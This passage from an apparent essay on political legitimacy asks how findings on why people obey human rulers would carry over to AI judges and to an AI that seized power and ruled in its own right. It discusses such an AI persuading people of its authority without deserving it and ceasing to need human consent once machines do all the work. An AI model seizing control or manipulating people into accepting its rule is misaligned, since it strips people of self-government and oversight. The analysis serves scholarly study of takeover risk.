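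The experiments give some support to contestation and clear reasons, since hearings and individual explanations raised fairness ratings. Integration has less support, although Tyran and Feld found that people contributed more under a penalty they had voted for. Abiri thinks fair procedures cannot make up for a lack of public authorship. For example, Meta set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what people may post and publishes its reasons. That may make individual decisions less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify Meta's power over public speech. However, many people keep using platforms whose authority they question, so a lack of legitimacy does not always lead people to stop cooperating.

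### AI that holds control in its own right

Experiments on AI judges provide little evidence about how people would respond to an AI that ruled by itself. In each scenario, a human government had appointed the algorithm, so participants may have accepted the algorithm's authority because they accepted the government's. An AI that had seized power would not have a government's backing. People might also react differently if they could not appeal to a human court.

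Findings about human rule can most reasonably be extended to control by or through AI when they depend on the people who obey rather than on who rules them. People would probably still respond more to a likely punishment than to a harsh but unlikely one. Those who cooperate only if others do would still resent free riders. People would have the same reasons to hide their opinions from an AI they feared. If each were waiting for others to protest first, apparent stability could still end suddenly. Even these inferences become weaker if the AI is much better than human governments at detecting what people think or keeping them from organizing.

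Inferring an AI's needs from those of human rulers is much riskier. Davidson and colleagues think that AI systems could preserve a coup leader's goals far into the future, and an AI ruling in its own right might last just as long. In Levi's theory, such a long time horizon would favour legitimacy, because a ruler who expects to last for centuries can wait twenty years for an honest tax service to pay for itself. But this reasoning applies only if the AI depends on human taxpayers.

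An AI that relied on people to run power stations or repair its equipment would have some of the same reasons as a human ruler to want willing help. A technician who hated the system could choose not to report a fault. If machines did all of this work, the AI would have no practical reason under either Levi's theory or Tyler's to seek anyone's consent. It might still treat people well, depending on its goals, but we can't predict those goals from research on why humans obey.

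An AI might also convince people of its authority without deserving it. It could listen patiently to everyone, give each person an individual explanation and never lose its temper. Davidson and colleagues include persuasion among the skills in which AI could surpass top human experts, and the German experiment found that even an empty explanation made decisions seem fairer. A poll showing that most people thought the AI was entitled to rule would therefore be weak evidence that it was. Beetham's conditions would be a better test because they require the AI to have gained power under established rules and people to have shown consent through their actions.
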